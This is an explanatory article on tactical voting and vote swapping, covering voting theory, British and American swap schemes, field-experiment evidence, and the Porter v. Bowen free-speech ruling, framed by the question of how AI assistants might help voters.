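# Should AI assistants help people vote tactically and swap votes?

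## What are tactical voting, vote swapping and vote buying?

Tactical voting, also called strategic voting, means voting for someone other than one's favourite to get a better result. In vote swapping, two or more voters, usually in different districts, each agree to vote the way another wants. Vote buying means giving money or another material benefit in return for a vote. Tactical voting is common, and vote buying is a crime in Britain and the United States. People disagree about whether vote swapping is more like tactical voting or vote buying.

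People now ask AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) which candidate has the best chance of stopping another, where to find someone to swap votes with, or how to get a few thousand strangers to swap votes too. Whether an assistant should help depends partly on what effects these practices have, and those effects depend on how elections count votes.

### Plurality voting and the spoiler effect

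Under plurality rule, also called first past the post, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half the total. Britain elects its House of Commons this way, with one member per constituency. In presidential elections, almost every US state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there.

A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* brings out the trouble with a third candidate. There are 21 voters. Eight like A best. Seven like B best and C second. Six like C best and B second. So 13 of the 21 put A last, and either B or C would beat A by 13 to 8 in a straight fight. With all three on the ballot, the result depends on who votes tactically:

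| What happens | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their favourite | 8 | 7 | 6 | A |
| C drops out | 8 | 13 | – | B |
| C's supporters vote for B | 8 | 13 | 0 | B |
| B's supporters vote for C | 8 | 0 | 13 | C |
| B's and C's supporters both switch | 8 | 6 | 7 | A |

In the first row, C is a spoiler, a losing candidate who changes the winner by standing. C's six supporters have also wasted their votes, in the usual sense that they voted for someone who lost. Some people also count a winner's surplus votes, those beyond what victory required, as wasted. This second sense matters for swapping because a one-sided district has many surplus votes. The third row shows a simple case of tactical voting. The same six people vote for B, their second choice, and B wins. If they had voted for C, their first choice, A would have won.

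The last row shows that if both groups vote tactically at once, in opposite directions, A wins again. How well a tactical vote works depends on the voter's information about how everyone else will vote, so tactical voters rely heavily on polls.

The textbook real case is Florida, which decided the US presidential election of 2000. Lecture slides titled *The Mathematics of Voting* put George W. Bush at 48.847% of the state's vote, Al Gore at 48.838% and the Green candidate Ralph Nader at 1.635%. Nader's share was about 180 times the gap between the other two, so if his voters had chosen between Bush and Gore instead, a lean towards Gore of less than one percentage point among them would have changed the result. Nobody can directly check how they would have voted, but a lean that small is a modest assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many other voters who ranked Nader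 first did vote for Gore.

### Gibbard's theorem

Voters can also gain by voting tactically under systems that let them rank the candidates, such as the Borda count. With four candidates, it gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, five voters rank four candidates and C wins with 10 points to A's 9. One voter's honest ranking is A, C, B, D. If she moves C to last place and submits A, B, D, C instead, C's total falls to 8, A's stays at 9, and her favourite wins.

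The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that the problem is general. If people's choices alone determine the outcome, with no element of chance, then no procedure except a trivial one can guarantee every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. At least sometimes, a voter's best ballot depends on how other people vote.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restated the earlier result for voting, which Mark Satterthwaite had also proved independently: a system without chance rules out tactical voting only if it makes one person a dictator or allows no more than two possible outcomes. With two candidates, voting for the one you prefer can never hurt you, so tactical voting only arises when there are three or more. Systems that use chance can also rule it out, but they are unappealing. An election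 could be decided by a single ballot drawn at random, or by a majority vote between two candidates drawn at random. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under either scheme, and Gibbard showed that every ranked-ballot system with this property is, in effect, a mixture of schemes about as unattractive as these.

In Gibbard's proof, a tactical voter "manipulates" the result, which means only that she gets a result she prefers by misrepresenting her preferences. The term sounds like an accusation but isn't meant as one. Even "misrepresenting" is a stretch for a plurality ballot, since voters are asked to choose a candidate, not to say whom they like best.

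The theorem leaves open how often voters are tempted to vote tactically, which varies a good deal between systems. Proportional elections in large districts leave much less room for tactics than plurality does, unless a party is close to the minimum share it needs to win seats. Under plurality, tactical voting is widespread. Cherwell's *Vote swaps* (2019), a report by the Oxford student newspaper on that year's British election, cites a poll in which one in four people planned to vote tactically. It also cites an estimate by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for a different voting system, that 6.5 million people did so in 2017. Even if those figures are too high, tactical voting is a normal part of elections, and how to do it is an ordinary question about voting.

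### The British swap: two marginal constituencies

When someone votes tactically, their favourite party loses a vote, which some people find hard to accept. In a vote swap, a voter somewhere else agrees to vote for that party in return.

British vote swaps usually pair voters in two marginal constituencies, meaning seats that could go either way. Caroline Donnelly, a Labour supporter whom Cherwell interviewed in 2019, lived in Cheltenham, where the Conservatives had beaten the Liberal Democrats by 2,569 votes in 2017, with Labour more than 20,000 behind. She voted Liberal Democrat, and in return her swap partner voted Labour in Warwick and Leamington, where just over 1,000 votes had separated Labour and the Conservatives.

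Count the votes and the appeal is obvious. Compared with two people each voting for their own party at home, the national totals come out the same: one vote for Labour, one for the Liberal Democrats. What changes is where the votes land. Each now counts in a seat where that party has a real chance of beating the Conservative. (The Conservatives held Cheltenham anyway, by 981 votes.)

Which parties' supporters can swap votes depends on where those parties are competitive. Before the 2024 election, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) described Green supporters pairing up with Labour voters, and Labour with Liberal Democrat voters, through the website Swap My Vote. The Greens had only four target seats, so there were few places where a Labour or Liberal Democrat partner's Green vote might help elect someone. Voters across the political spectrum can swap. In 2019, some Labour and Conservative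 voters in Scotland swapped with each other to keep out the Scottish National Party. Swap My Vote is non-partisan, but Tom de Grunwald, who runs it, told Byline Times that almost all its users were on the progressive side.

### The American swap: a swing state and a safe state

A US presidential election is a set of state contests, nearly all of them winner-take-all. An extra Democratic vote in Michigan might help decide who becomes president, but one in California won't. American vote swaps exploit this difference. A third-party supporter in a swing state (the presidential equivalent of a marginal district) votes for a major-party candidate, and in return a supporter of that candidate in a safe state votes for the third party.

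Vote swapping became popular in 2000. The journalists Bose and Afreen (2024), writing for the news organisation Votebeat, trace the idea to an article by Jamie Raskin, then a law professor and later a congressman. Websites soon offered to pair Nader supporters in states such as Florida with Gore supporters in states such as Massachusetts or Texas.

Swap Your Vote, a 2024 revival, was for people who were angry about US support for Israel's war in Gaza but did not want to help Donald Trump. According to The Intercept's *Swing-State Voters Disillusioned With Kamala Harris...* (2024), a voter in a close state such as Georgia signed up on the website, which connected her with voters in a safely Democratic state. She voted for Kamala Harris, and they cast a protest vote against the administration's foreign policy. The partners introduced themselves and confirmed the swap by email, according to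 Bose and Afreen, and the swing-state voter could say what protest vote she wanted. Some asked for a vote for the Green candidate, Jill Stein, and others for a write-in such as "Arms embargo".

Swap Your Vote offered two protest votes for each Harris vote. Rae Abileah, who launched it, said swing-state voters had asked for this because voting for Harris was a heavy thing to ask of them. The second protest vote also changes the arithmetic. Take one Stein supporter in Michigan and two Harris supporters in California:

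| | Michigan | California | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | Stein | Harris, Harris | Harris 2, Stein 1 |
| One-for-one | Harris | Stein, Harris | Harris 2, Stein 1 |
| Two-for-one | Harris | Stein, Stein | Harris 1, Stein 2 |

The two-for-one deal leaves Harris with one vote fewer nationally but one more in Michigan, which is a good trade for a Harris supporter who only cares who becomes president. The Greens gain a vote nationally, which helps because 5% of the national vote would have made the party eligible for federal funding. Unlike the Cheltenham swap, where both votes went where they might help elect someone, only the Michigan vote can do that here. The California votes add to the Greens' national total or register a protest.

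Landslide PAC, the political fundraising committee that ran the site, advertised that the protest voter's two votes would come "without any risk of helping Trump". That is true only if the safe state is as safe as assumed. The gain for Harris also depends on what the Michigan voter would otherwise have done. If that voter would have reluctantly voted for Harris anyway, Harris loses two votes in California and gains none in Michigan.

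### Buying, logrolling and party pacts

A matching service is a website or app that pairs voters but doesn't enforce the swap. Swap My Vote's *FAQ* describes its role as introducing two people with complementary preferences, who then have to trust each other. It says that nothing changes hands and the ballot stays secret, and contrasts this with selling a vote or forcing someone to vote against their will.

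Vote swapping differs from vote buying in what the voter gets. Someone who sells a vote for £50 is £50 better off whoever wins, and need not care about the election. A swapper gets another person's vote, which has no value except as a vote. But Michael Morley, an election law professor whom Bose and Afreen interviewed, said a court could treat a promise to vote a certain way as a kind of payment, much like cash or services. A US federal appeals court took the opposite view in 2007, partly because no money changed hands.

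Another election law scholar, Richard Hasen, compared vote swapping to logrolling, in which legislators agree to support each other's bills. Legislators may not take anything of value for their votes, but some people argue that bribery laws should not cover purely political exchanges, and Hasen said one could argue the same for swaps. But swaps are harder to police because people vote in secret, so a voter may never find out that a swap partner broke the agreement. Legislators usually vote on the record and have to deal with each other again soon, so breaking an agreement has consequences for them.

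Pacts between parties change which candidates appear on the ballot paper. In 2019, under a deal called Unite to Remain, British parties opposed to Brexit stood aside for one another in some seats. A pact removes an option from every voter in the constituency, whereas a swap binds only the people who agree to it, and only loosely. Anni Adams chaired the Liberal Democrats on the Isle of Wight, where her party had stood down for the Greens. Cherwell reported that, with no Liberal Democrat to vote for, she swapped with a Green voter in Cambridge and so got a Liberal Democrat vote there.

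### Four levels of help

What people ask of an AI assistant in this area falls into four levels, according to how much the assistant does and how many people's votes are involved:

1. Explaining tactics: what a spoiler is, or how a swap works.
2. Advising one voter: which candidate this person, in this district, should vote for.
3. Finding a swap partner: introducing the voter to someone who wants the opposite trade.
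4. Organising many voters: running a tactical voting or swapping campaign.

Explaining tactics is textbook material, and the answer can be the same for every user.

Advising one voter means naming a candidate. Often this is conditional advice, of the form "if your aim is X, then vote Y", where the user supplies the aim. It can also be voting advice, which recommends a candidate without an "if". Both require current local facts. Best for Britain's *Tactical Voting Toolkit*, a campaign group's briefing, says that tactical voting works only if voters know the local factors and the order in which the candidates are polling. It warns that past results are a poor guide after large swings and boundary changes. Outdated information can do harm. In the 21-voter example, A would win if an assistant sent C's supporters to B and B's supporters to C.

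To swap votes, a person has to find a partner who wants the trade. An AI assistant could point them to a matching service or do the matching itself, which is more work than it sounds. Swap My Vote, for example, requires a verified mobile number and shows each user's name, constituency and voting preferences to possible partners. Unconfirmed swaps expire after an hour. Whoever does the matching also holds a list of how named people intend to vote.

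Organising many voters includes running whole campaigns. Best for Britain published voting recommendations for each seat. Its stated aim was to keep the Conservatives out of government for a decade, and it said it might recommend only Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, the Scottish National Party or Plaid Cymru. Swap Your Vote relied on about 40 volunteers, who posted on social media, matched swappers and ran the website. An organiser could now ask an AI assistant to do much of that work.

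## How much does a vote swap gain, and do partners keep their word?

Suppose a voter in a swing state prefers a third-party candidate who can't win, and strongly dislikes one of the two major-party candidates. She can vote for her favourite, vote tactically for the other major-party candidate, or swap. What each choice is worth to her depends on five quantities:

- *d* is the decisive-vote probability, the chance that one extra vote changes who wins.
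- *V* is the value she puts on stopping the candidate she dislikes.
- *e* is the value to her of one protest vote, whether she or a partner casts it.
- *k* is the number of swap partners she gets.
- *r* is the chance that each partner complies.

A tactical vote helps only if it decides the election, so it is worth *dV*. A swap adds *kre*, the protest votes she can expect from her partners. The table's last column assumes that *dV* = 0.6, *e* = 1, *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.8.

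| Choice | Value to her | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for her favourite, no swap | *e* | 1 |
| Vote tactically, no swap | *dV* | 0.6 |
| Swap and keep her word | *dV* + *kre* | 1.4 |
| Swap and break her word | *e* + *kre* | 1.8 |

Without a swap, she votes for her favourite, because that vote is worth 1 to her and a tactical vote is worth 0.6. Keeping a swap is worth 1.4, so the offer gives her a reason to vote tactically. But breaking it is worth 1.8, because she gets her partner's protest vote and still casts her own.

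The partner's vote is worth the same to her whether or not she keeps her word, so her gain from cheating is always *e* − *dV*. This is positive for exactly those voters who would not vote tactically without a swap. If *dV* is larger than *e*, she has no reason to cheat, but she would have voted tactically anyway, so her swap gains the major-party candidate nothing. Offering two partners instead of one makes swapping more attractive, because a kept swap is now worth 2.2, but a broken one is worth 2.6, so her gain from cheating is still 0.4.

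So swaps that change votes depend on honesty, because the secret ballot means that nobody can check. She will keep her word if breaking it would bother her by more than 0.4. Her partner in the safe state could cheat too, by accepting her swing-state vote and still voting for the major-party candidate at home. Her trust in the partner therefore matters as well, and in the example *r* has to be above 0.4 for a kept swap to beat simply voting for her favourite.

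The probability *d* is tiny. West (2017), in *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*, put the average American's chance of deciding the 2016 election at about one in 60 million. For swing-state voters on Make Mine Count, the matching service where West volunteered, the average was about 2.5 times as high, at one in 24 million. If *d* is one in 24 million, *dV* = 0.6 means that stopping the candidate is worth about 14 million protest votes to her. That makes sense if she is thinking about the whole country rather than only about herself.

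### A randomised experiment

In *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2018) expected swaps to change very few votes. Some third-party supporters would vote for the lesser evil anyway, so a swap is a bonus that doesn't change their own vote. He thought few swappers would otherwise have voted for their favourite, since a stranger's vote in a safe state is an odd reason to change your own. He also considered a "faithless swapper" prediction, in which people accept a swap and then vote for their favourite regardless.

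To find out, he ran an experiment during the 2016 election with TrumpTraders.org, which paired third-party supporters in swing states with Hillary Clinton supporters in safe states. Of the third-party supporters who had signed up, he randomly assigned 4,000 to the normal matching process and another 500 to a control group. The control group got no match, and it looked to them as if the site had failed to find one. After the election, he emailed everyone a survey asking how they had voted.

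In the control group, 25% reported voting for Clinton, compared with 57% of those Coppock had assigned to matching. Third-party voting fell by 35 percentage points, and he found no effect on turnout or votes for Donald Trump. If those answers are accurate, many people voted tactically because of a swap even though they could have cheated without anyone knowing. Coppock suggested that they may have felt a mild obligation to their partner, or that the swap gave them "permission" to depart from the norm of voting sincerely.

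These numbers come from only the 218 of 4,500 people who answered the survey. The control group's share works out to about 26 people, of whom about six said they had voted for Clinton. With a standard error of 8 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 48 points. The votes are also self-reported, and although Coppock promised anonymity, someone who had broken a swap would still have a reason to lie or ignore the email.

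The increase in swaps is also too small to account for the whole rise in Clinton's share. Of the people he assigned to matching, 37% said they had successfully swapped, compared with 15% of the control group, who may have misremembered or found a partner elsewhere. Even if every extra swap changed a vote, that 22-point difference should have raised Clinton's share by 22 points at most, but it rose by 32. Chance could easily explain the discrepancy in a sample this small. Chatting with a Clinton supporter may also have persuaded some people who never agreed to a swap.

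West's records from Make Mine Count give a similar figure. The site made about 300 pairs. West counted the pairs who had exchanged messages, read a sample of 100 messages, and estimated that 132 pairs completed a swap, or 0.44 swaps per pair. If a quarter of the swing-state voters would have backed Clinton anyway, as in Coppock's control group, each pair added about 0.33 Clinton votes, compared with Coppock's estimate of 0.32. Both estimates are rough, and their close agreement is partly luck, but a third of a vote per match is a reasonable working figure.

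### Do the safe-state partners comply?

Coppock surveyed only the swing-state side. He asked whether people on sites like TrumpTraders could be trusted to swap if they said they would, and 54% said yes, but that trust may be too high or too low. In West's sample of 100 messages, one person had promised to swap and then reneged. But people who break a promise don't usually send a message about it, so the true number could be much higher.

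Organisers can't do much to make partners keep their word. Rae Abileah of Swap Your Vote acknowledged to The Intercept that swing-state voters had no way to make sure their partners followed through. Swap My Vote sends users a polling-day link to tell their partner they have voted, but this doesn't prove whom they voted for. Swap My Vote also asks users not to photograph their ballots.

Some people who change their minds about a swap do say so. In GOOD's *The Tech Election*, a first-person account of swapping in Canada's 2011 election, the writer, a Liberal supporter in Montreal, agreed to vote Green in return for a Liberal vote in Kitchener, Ontario, where the Liberals had lost by 17 votes. When polls showed the Montreal seat had become close, the writer cancelled and found a new partner who wanted a vote that counted there.

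Many users of Make Mine Count worried about sabotage by Trump supporters posing as swappers. West thought this fear was mostly misplaced. A Trump supporter who tricked a Californian into voting for a third party would not have hurt Clinton's chances, because she was going to win California anyway. At worst, the impostor would have taken up a match that a genuine swapper could have used.

### How many people have swapped?

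Nearly all the figures come from organisers. Some are counts of sign-ups, some of people whom a site introduced to each other, and a few of agreed swaps. After the 2000 election, VoteTrader.org, one of that year's matching services, added up the totals for eleven American sites, some of them estimated. Fortune (2016) quoted a co-founder of Trump Traders as saying that the site had matched 40,000 voters by the day before the 2016 election. The site later advertised 45,000 sign-ups.

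Swap Your Vote grew fast at the end of the 2024 campaign. An organiser told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Not sold on Harris over Gaza yet anti-Trump...*, 2024) that more than 2,300 people had signed up by the Friday before the election. By Monday the site's count was over 8,000, and its final figure was 15,356.

| Election | Service | Signed up | Matched or swapped | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
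| US 2000 | Eleven sites | 36,025 | 16,024 swaps | VoteTrader.org, partly estimated |
| US 2016 | Trump Traders | 45,000 | 40,000 people matched | Organisers |
| US 2016 | Make Mine Count | 2,319 | About 600 people matched, 132 swaps | Organisers; swaps estimated by West |
| US 2016 | Balanced Rebellion | 66,429 | 61,638 people matched | Organisers, two months before the election |
| US 2024 | Swap Your Vote | 15,356 | No figure | Organisers |
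| Canada 2008 | VotePair | About 6,000 | More than 2,800 people | Organisers |
| Canada 2011 | VotePair | 7,522 | 1,713 swaps | Organisers |

Unlike the others, Balanced Rebellion paired a reluctant Clinton voter with a reluctant Trump voter, and both agreed to vote for the Libertarian, Gary Johnson.

Only partial figures are available for Britain. New Statesman (2015) reported over 1,000 sign-ups about a week after Swap My Vote launched. In 2024 its founder told Byline Times that "thousands" were involved. Its mailing list, shared with two partner groups, had 200,000 supporters, who had not necessarily swapped votes. The site's closing notice for the 2024 election gives no total.

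Vote-swapping sites gain far fewer swing-state votes than they have sign-ups. Make Mine Count had 2,319 accounts and produced an estimated 132 swing-state votes for Clinton, about one for every 18 accounts. Some people lived in the wrong kind of state for the swap they wanted, and others voted early, forgetting they had signed up. The biggest problem was that the site's Clinton supporters in safe states far outnumbered its third-party supporters in swing states. Swap Your Vote matched each swing-state voter with two people who would cast protest votes elsewhere, so its 15,356 sign-ups could have produced at most about 5,100 swing-state votes for Harris, and only if everyone had found a match and kept their word.

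West estimated that Make Mine Count raised Clinton's chance of winning by about one in 210,000, and that all the swapping sites together raised it by perhaps one in 15,000. These effects are tiny, but Make Mine Count took only 50 to 90 hours of work and cost $1,310. West reckoned that it was about six times as productive per hour as knocking on doors. Landslide PAC claimed that Swap Your Vote delivered "new" swing-state Harris votes in 2024 for less than a tenth of the cost of any other programme it knew of, but some of those voters would probably have backed Harris anyway.

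### Would more swaps have elected Al Gore?

Supporters of swapping sometimes say that about 550 more swaps in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000. George W. Bush's official margin there was 537 votes, according to the A-Mark Foundation. Marin Exler, an organiser of Swap Your Vote, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a lower number, 200. That figure seems to come from a Florida Supreme Court ruling that cut the margin to 193 votes. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling a few days later.

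The claim that 550 would have been enough assumes that every swap changes a vote. A Nader supporter who switches to Gore narrows the gap by one vote, but someone who would have voted for Gore anyway, or who breaks the agreement, doesn't narrow it. If each match adds 0.32 votes, as in Coppock's experiment, closing a 537-vote gap would take about 1,680 more matches. Given the uncertainty in his estimate, the number could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 3,300.

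VoteTrader.org counted 1,412 Florida swaps in 2000, so 1,680 more would have more than doubled the total. That may have been possible, since 1,680 is under 2% of Nader's 97,488 votes in the state, and a legal threat had closed some of the sites about a week before the election. West pointed out that Trump Traders alone had more than 5,000 participants in Florida in 2016, and counted them as swaps, although the site described them as sign-ups. At 0.32 votes each, 5,000 swaps would have been worth 1,600 votes, about three times Gore's deficit.

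Applying the 2016 rate to 2000 is only illustrative, because Coppock studied supporters of Gary Johnson, Evan McMullin and Jill Stein who wanted to stop Trump, and Nader supporters may have felt differently about stopping Bush. Swapping could still have changed the result in Florida, but it would probably have taken a couple of thousand more people, not a few hundred.

### How many people vote tactically?

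Tactical voting is much more common than swapping, but estimates vary with the question. Nicholls and Hayton's *Splitting the tactical vote?* cites research from 2006 that put it at around one voter in ten, based on direct measures in the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Polls about people's plans give higher figures. Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* reports that before the 2024 election, 19% of British voters intended to vote mainly to keep another party out, though some of them will have been voting for their favourite party anyway. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* estimates that 17% of voters, or about five million people, did vote tactically that year, but the group was campaigning for tactical voting.

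Rea (2019), in *Could tactical voting actually alter the election result?*, reported polling in which most Labour and Liberal Democrat voters said they wouldn't vote tactically against the Conservatives even if they knew their own candidate couldn't win. A swap might persuade these voters.

### Do recommendation sites change results?

Websites that tell people how to vote tactically seem to change how people vote. The best evidence comes from the 2019 British election, when Best for Britain based its advice on a statistical model that estimated support in each constituency from a large national survey. It usually recommended the anti-Brexit party with the best chance of beating the Conservatives, according to the model.

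The political scientist Chris Hanretty recognised this as a natural experiment. The Liberal Democrats got the recommendation in seats where the model put them fractionally ahead of their nearest anti-Brexit rival, but not in seats where it put them fractionally behind. The two groups of seats should otherwise have been much alike, so a jump in the Liberal Democrat vote between them is probably due to the recommendation. Hanretty's *Tactical voting advice sites* found a jump of about four and a half percentage points, roughly twice the advantage of being a sitting MP. Pack's *Did tactical voting sites benefit the Liberal Democrats?* reported Hanretty's first estimates, which were about 5 points for Best for Britain and 2.6 for a rival site, Remain United.

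That effect is surprisingly large, because only 6% of people in the British Election Study listed tactical voting sites among the sources they used in deciding how to vote. If the share was the same in these seats, three-quarters of those users would have had to switch to the Liberal Democrats to produce the whole effect. Much of it probably came indirectly, through leaflets and news coverage, or because the party sent more campaigners to seats where the sites recommended it.

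Advice that moves votes may not change who wins, and it can backfire. Nicholls and Hayton argue that like-minded voters face a coordination problem, as in the 21-voter example. Voters traditionally looked at who came first or second in the previous election. If a site's advice matches that result, most of them learn nothing new from it. If the advice differs, it may be right about who is stronger and still split the vote, since most people will never see it.

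Kensington may be an example. Labour held the seat going into the 2019 election, but Best for Britain at first recommended the Liberal Democrats, who had won only 12% there in 2017. It later switched to Labour. The Conservatives beat Labour by 150 votes, with the Liberal Democrats third on 21%. Nobody knows whether the early advice changed the result, but a site with millions of visitors could easily have moved 150 votes. Hanretty was less worried about conflicting advice in general. By the end of the campaign the main sites agreed in most seats, and most of the seats where they disagreed were hard to predict by any measure.

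The boldest claims about 2024 come from campaigners. Best for Britain estimates that 91 Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs owe their seats to tactical voting, including by people who didn't use a website. The Movement Forward's *2024 UK General Election Results* says that 1.5 million people looked up their tactical vote on its site, StopTheTories.Vote. The site had over 1,000 visitors in Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes, and The Movement Forward says it can "comfortably" take credit for tipping seats like that.

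It may well be right about Hendon, where 15 visitors out of 1,000 would have been enough to change the result, but it has no figure for how many of them had already decided to vote Labour. The claim is harder to believe in North East Hampshire, where the Liberal Democrats won by 634 votes and the site had 5,300 visitors. About one visitor in eight would have had to vote Liberal Democrat because of the advice, or about one in sixteen if they had all switched from the Conservatives. Such a switch is unlikely, because a site called StopTheTories probably attracted few Conservative voters.

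## Where are vote swapping and organised tactical voting legal?

In the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, anyone may vote tactically or publish advice on how to do it. A ban on tactical voting would be unworkable because officials can't see a voter's reasons. Vote swapping is harder to classify because all five countries make it a crime to give or take something valuable for a vote, and a swapper gives one vote in return for another. Legislators wrote these laws with cash and free drink in mind and mostly left open whether a promised vote counts as something valuable.

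### California's threat to prosecute

The fullest answer from any court is *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), an opinion Judge Raymond Fisher wrote for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

The case began with two websites from the 2000 presidential election. Alan Porter and Anand Ranganathan created votexchange2000.com on 23 October, and William Cody created voteswap2000.com three days later. Visitors to Cody's site entered their state and the candidate they supported. The site then put Nader supporters in swing states in email contact with Gore supporters in safe states, and left them to agree a swap. It matched 5,041 people. It didn't check where anyone lived, and it described a swap to partners as "just a friendly agreement". Votexchange2000.com worked in much the same way but was open to supporters of any third party.

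On 30 October, eight days before the election, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, wrote to the owners of voteswap2000.com, accusing them of brokering votes and of criminal conspiracy, and threatening to prosecute them. He relied mainly on a section of the state's election code that forbids people to accept money, gifts, loans or other "valuable consideration" for voting. Rushing (2002), in *Vote Swapping and Free Speech*, reports that Jones read this to cover any inducement to vote a certain way.

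The owners switched off the matching system at once and emailed everyone they had matched, warning that swapping might be illegal. The people running Porter's site closed its matching system when they heard the news. Californians couldn't use voteswap2000.com to swap anyway, because it classed their state as only leaning towards Gore. Jones took no action against websites that argued for swapping but didn't match anyone.

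Cody and Porter sued five days before the election, along with two voters who had wanted to use the sites. The trial judge refused to let the sites reopen in time, and the case continued for almost seven years, largely over whether there was still anything to decide. A later secretary of state, Kevin Shelley, had promised not to act against such sites until the legislature clarified the law. The appeals judges thought this promise wasn't enough to end the case, because his successors could abandon it.

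### Why the judges treated swaps as protected speech

Fisher concluded that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protected the matching system, the emails between partners and the agreements they reached.

The matching system gave people a useful piece of information, the email address of someone who wanted the opposite trade. It also expressed a political view, since anyone signing up could see that its creators supported third parties and worried about winner-take-all elections. The emails were an easier case because two citizens discussing whom to vote for is the kind of speech the First Amendment most clearly protects. Fisher thought the agreements expressed support for particular candidates and a fear that a state's electoral votes would go to someone most of its voters opposed.

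California's main reply was that vote swapping is a form of vote buying. Fisher answered with *Brown v. Hartlage*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a candidate who had promised to take a pay cut if elected. The Supreme Court allowed the promise, although voters stood to save a little tax, because it offered them a benefit as citizens rather than the private profit a bribe offers. Fisher treated vote swapping like the pay cut, since all a swapper gains is a slightly better chance of the election result he wants.

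That describes Gore's supporters better than Nader's, who also wanted federal funding for the Greens. But the money would have gone to the party, so the swappers made no private profit.

California's lawyer also more or less conceded at the hearing that two people who agree to swap votes without using a website break no state law. This hurt the state's case, because if the swap itself is legal, it is hard to see why introducing the two people should be a crime.

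### Corruption, fraud and the Electoral College

A state may sometimes restrict speech for a good enough reason. Fisher used the test that the Supreme Court set in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) for laws restricting conduct that carries a message. The government must be acting within its powers, for an important purpose unrelated to suppressing opinions, and must restrict expression no more than that purpose requires. Courts apply a stricter test to restrictions on pure speech. Fisher didn't decide which kind of case this was, because California failed even the easier test.

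One of California's three reasons for closing the sites was to prevent corruption, which Fisher took to mean illicit payments. Neither site encouraged anyone to trade a vote for money, and Porter's warned users to "stay away from the money". California had no evidence that any user had offered or accepted money, so closing the sites did nothing to prevent corruption.

Fraud was a more serious worry. Users could lie about where they lived, trade the same vote several times using different email addresses, or promise votes they didn't intend to cast. Closing the sites prevented this, but Fisher thought California had gone further than it needed to. Nobody had shown that any fraud took place, and both sites had warned their users about it. The state could have required stronger warnings, or proof of identity and address through a driving licence or voter registration number. California made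 no attempt to show that such measures wouldn't work, as it was required to do.

The lack of evidence of fraud offers limited reassurance, because the sites ran for only about a week and the secret ballot hides the easiest fraud, breaking the promise. Fisher also argued that widespread fraud was impractical because a cheat had to email each victim separately with a plausible story and couldn't "automate" the process. Chatbots can now hold thousands of such conversations at once, so that argument is much weaker than it was in 2007.

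California's last reason was that swapping would subvert the Electoral College, the state-by-state system for choosing the president. Fisher doubted that this was a legitimate concern, and he didn't think swapping subverted the system anyway. He imagined a state with 49% for Bush, 48% for Gore and 3% for Nader, in which all the Nader supporters prefer Gore to Bush. If they all swap, Gore wins by 51% to 49%. Everyone still votes once, in their own state, and the state still gives its electoral votes to whoever gets the most votes there.

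### What the court left undecided

The plaintiffs won on free speech but got no damages from Jones. American officials have "qualified immunity", which means they don't have to pay for violating someone's constitutional rights unless the law was already clear. In 2000 no court had considered vote swapping. The secretaries of state of Oregon and Minnesota thought, like Jones, that it was illegal under their states' laws, while those of Maine, Michigan and Nebraska thought it was legal.

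Fisher held that the Constitution forbade Jones to shut down the sites, whether or not California's election code covers vote swapping. He didn't rule on that question, and he gave no opinion on milder regulation, such as compulsory identity checks. A state in the Ninth Circuit could therefore still try to require such checks or license matching services.

He praised only swapping efforts made "honestly and without money changing hands". A service that paid people to swap, or that invented swap partners, would get little help from the decision.

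### The dissent and Hasen's doubts

California asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but most of the judges declined (*Porter v. Jones*, 2008). Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that a promise to vote for someone is a thing of value. If so, each partner in a swap both buys and sells a vote, even though no money changes hands.

This is a quite plausible reading of the California code. "Consideration" is the legal term for what each side gives in a bargain, and in contract law a promise often qualifies. Swappers value what they get, or they wouldn't swap. But the argument is weaker on the constitutional question, because a state can't remove First Amendment protection from an activity by defining it as bribery.

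The law professor Eugene Volokh replied to the dissenters on his blog, the Volokh Conspiracy. He pointed out that candidates win votes by promising to vote a certain way in office, which also exchanges one political act for another. In *One More Vote-Swapping Example*, he imagined a website where citizens pledge their votes to a candidate who pledges to support gun rights. He thought the site would be plainly constitutional, although paying the candidate $10,000 for the same pledge would be a bribe.

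Volokh's examples show that trading political promises can't always be bribery. Swaps are harder to police than candidates' promises, which is a reason to worry about cheating but doesn't make a swap more like a sale. Fisher has the stronger argument on vote buying. People usually object to buying votes because it lets the rich turn money into political power, but a swapper has only one vote to trade, however rich they are.

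Other courts may disagree with the Ninth Circuit. In 2016 Jamie Raskin, whose article had helped to start vote swapping, said that the court's decision had made it legal. Richard Hasen called this a "gross oversimplification" on his Election Law Blog. He was unsure whether swapping counted as illegal vote buying, and thought it "quite possible" that another court would side with the dissenters. He preferred to remove the need for swaps by letting voters rank the candidates.

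### How far the ruling reaches

Federal trial judges in the Ninth Circuit's nine states, which include California, Oregon, Arizona and Nevada, have to follow *Porter v. Bowen*. Federal judges elsewhere don't have to, and state courts can reach their own conclusions about the First Amendment unless the US Supreme Court has ruled on the question. Officials in Oregon can no longer safely treat a matching site as a criminal enterprise, but the decision doesn't bind officials in Minnesota.

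The ruling also does not bind courts in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin or Georgia, where many recent swing-state voters have lived. A swap usually joins voters in two states, so a Californian who swaps with a Pennsylvanian can rely on binding precedent, but her partner can cite the ruling only as persuasive authority. The partner's risk seems small in practice, because prosecutors would have to prove what two people had privately agreed and then defend the case against a detailed appellate opinion.

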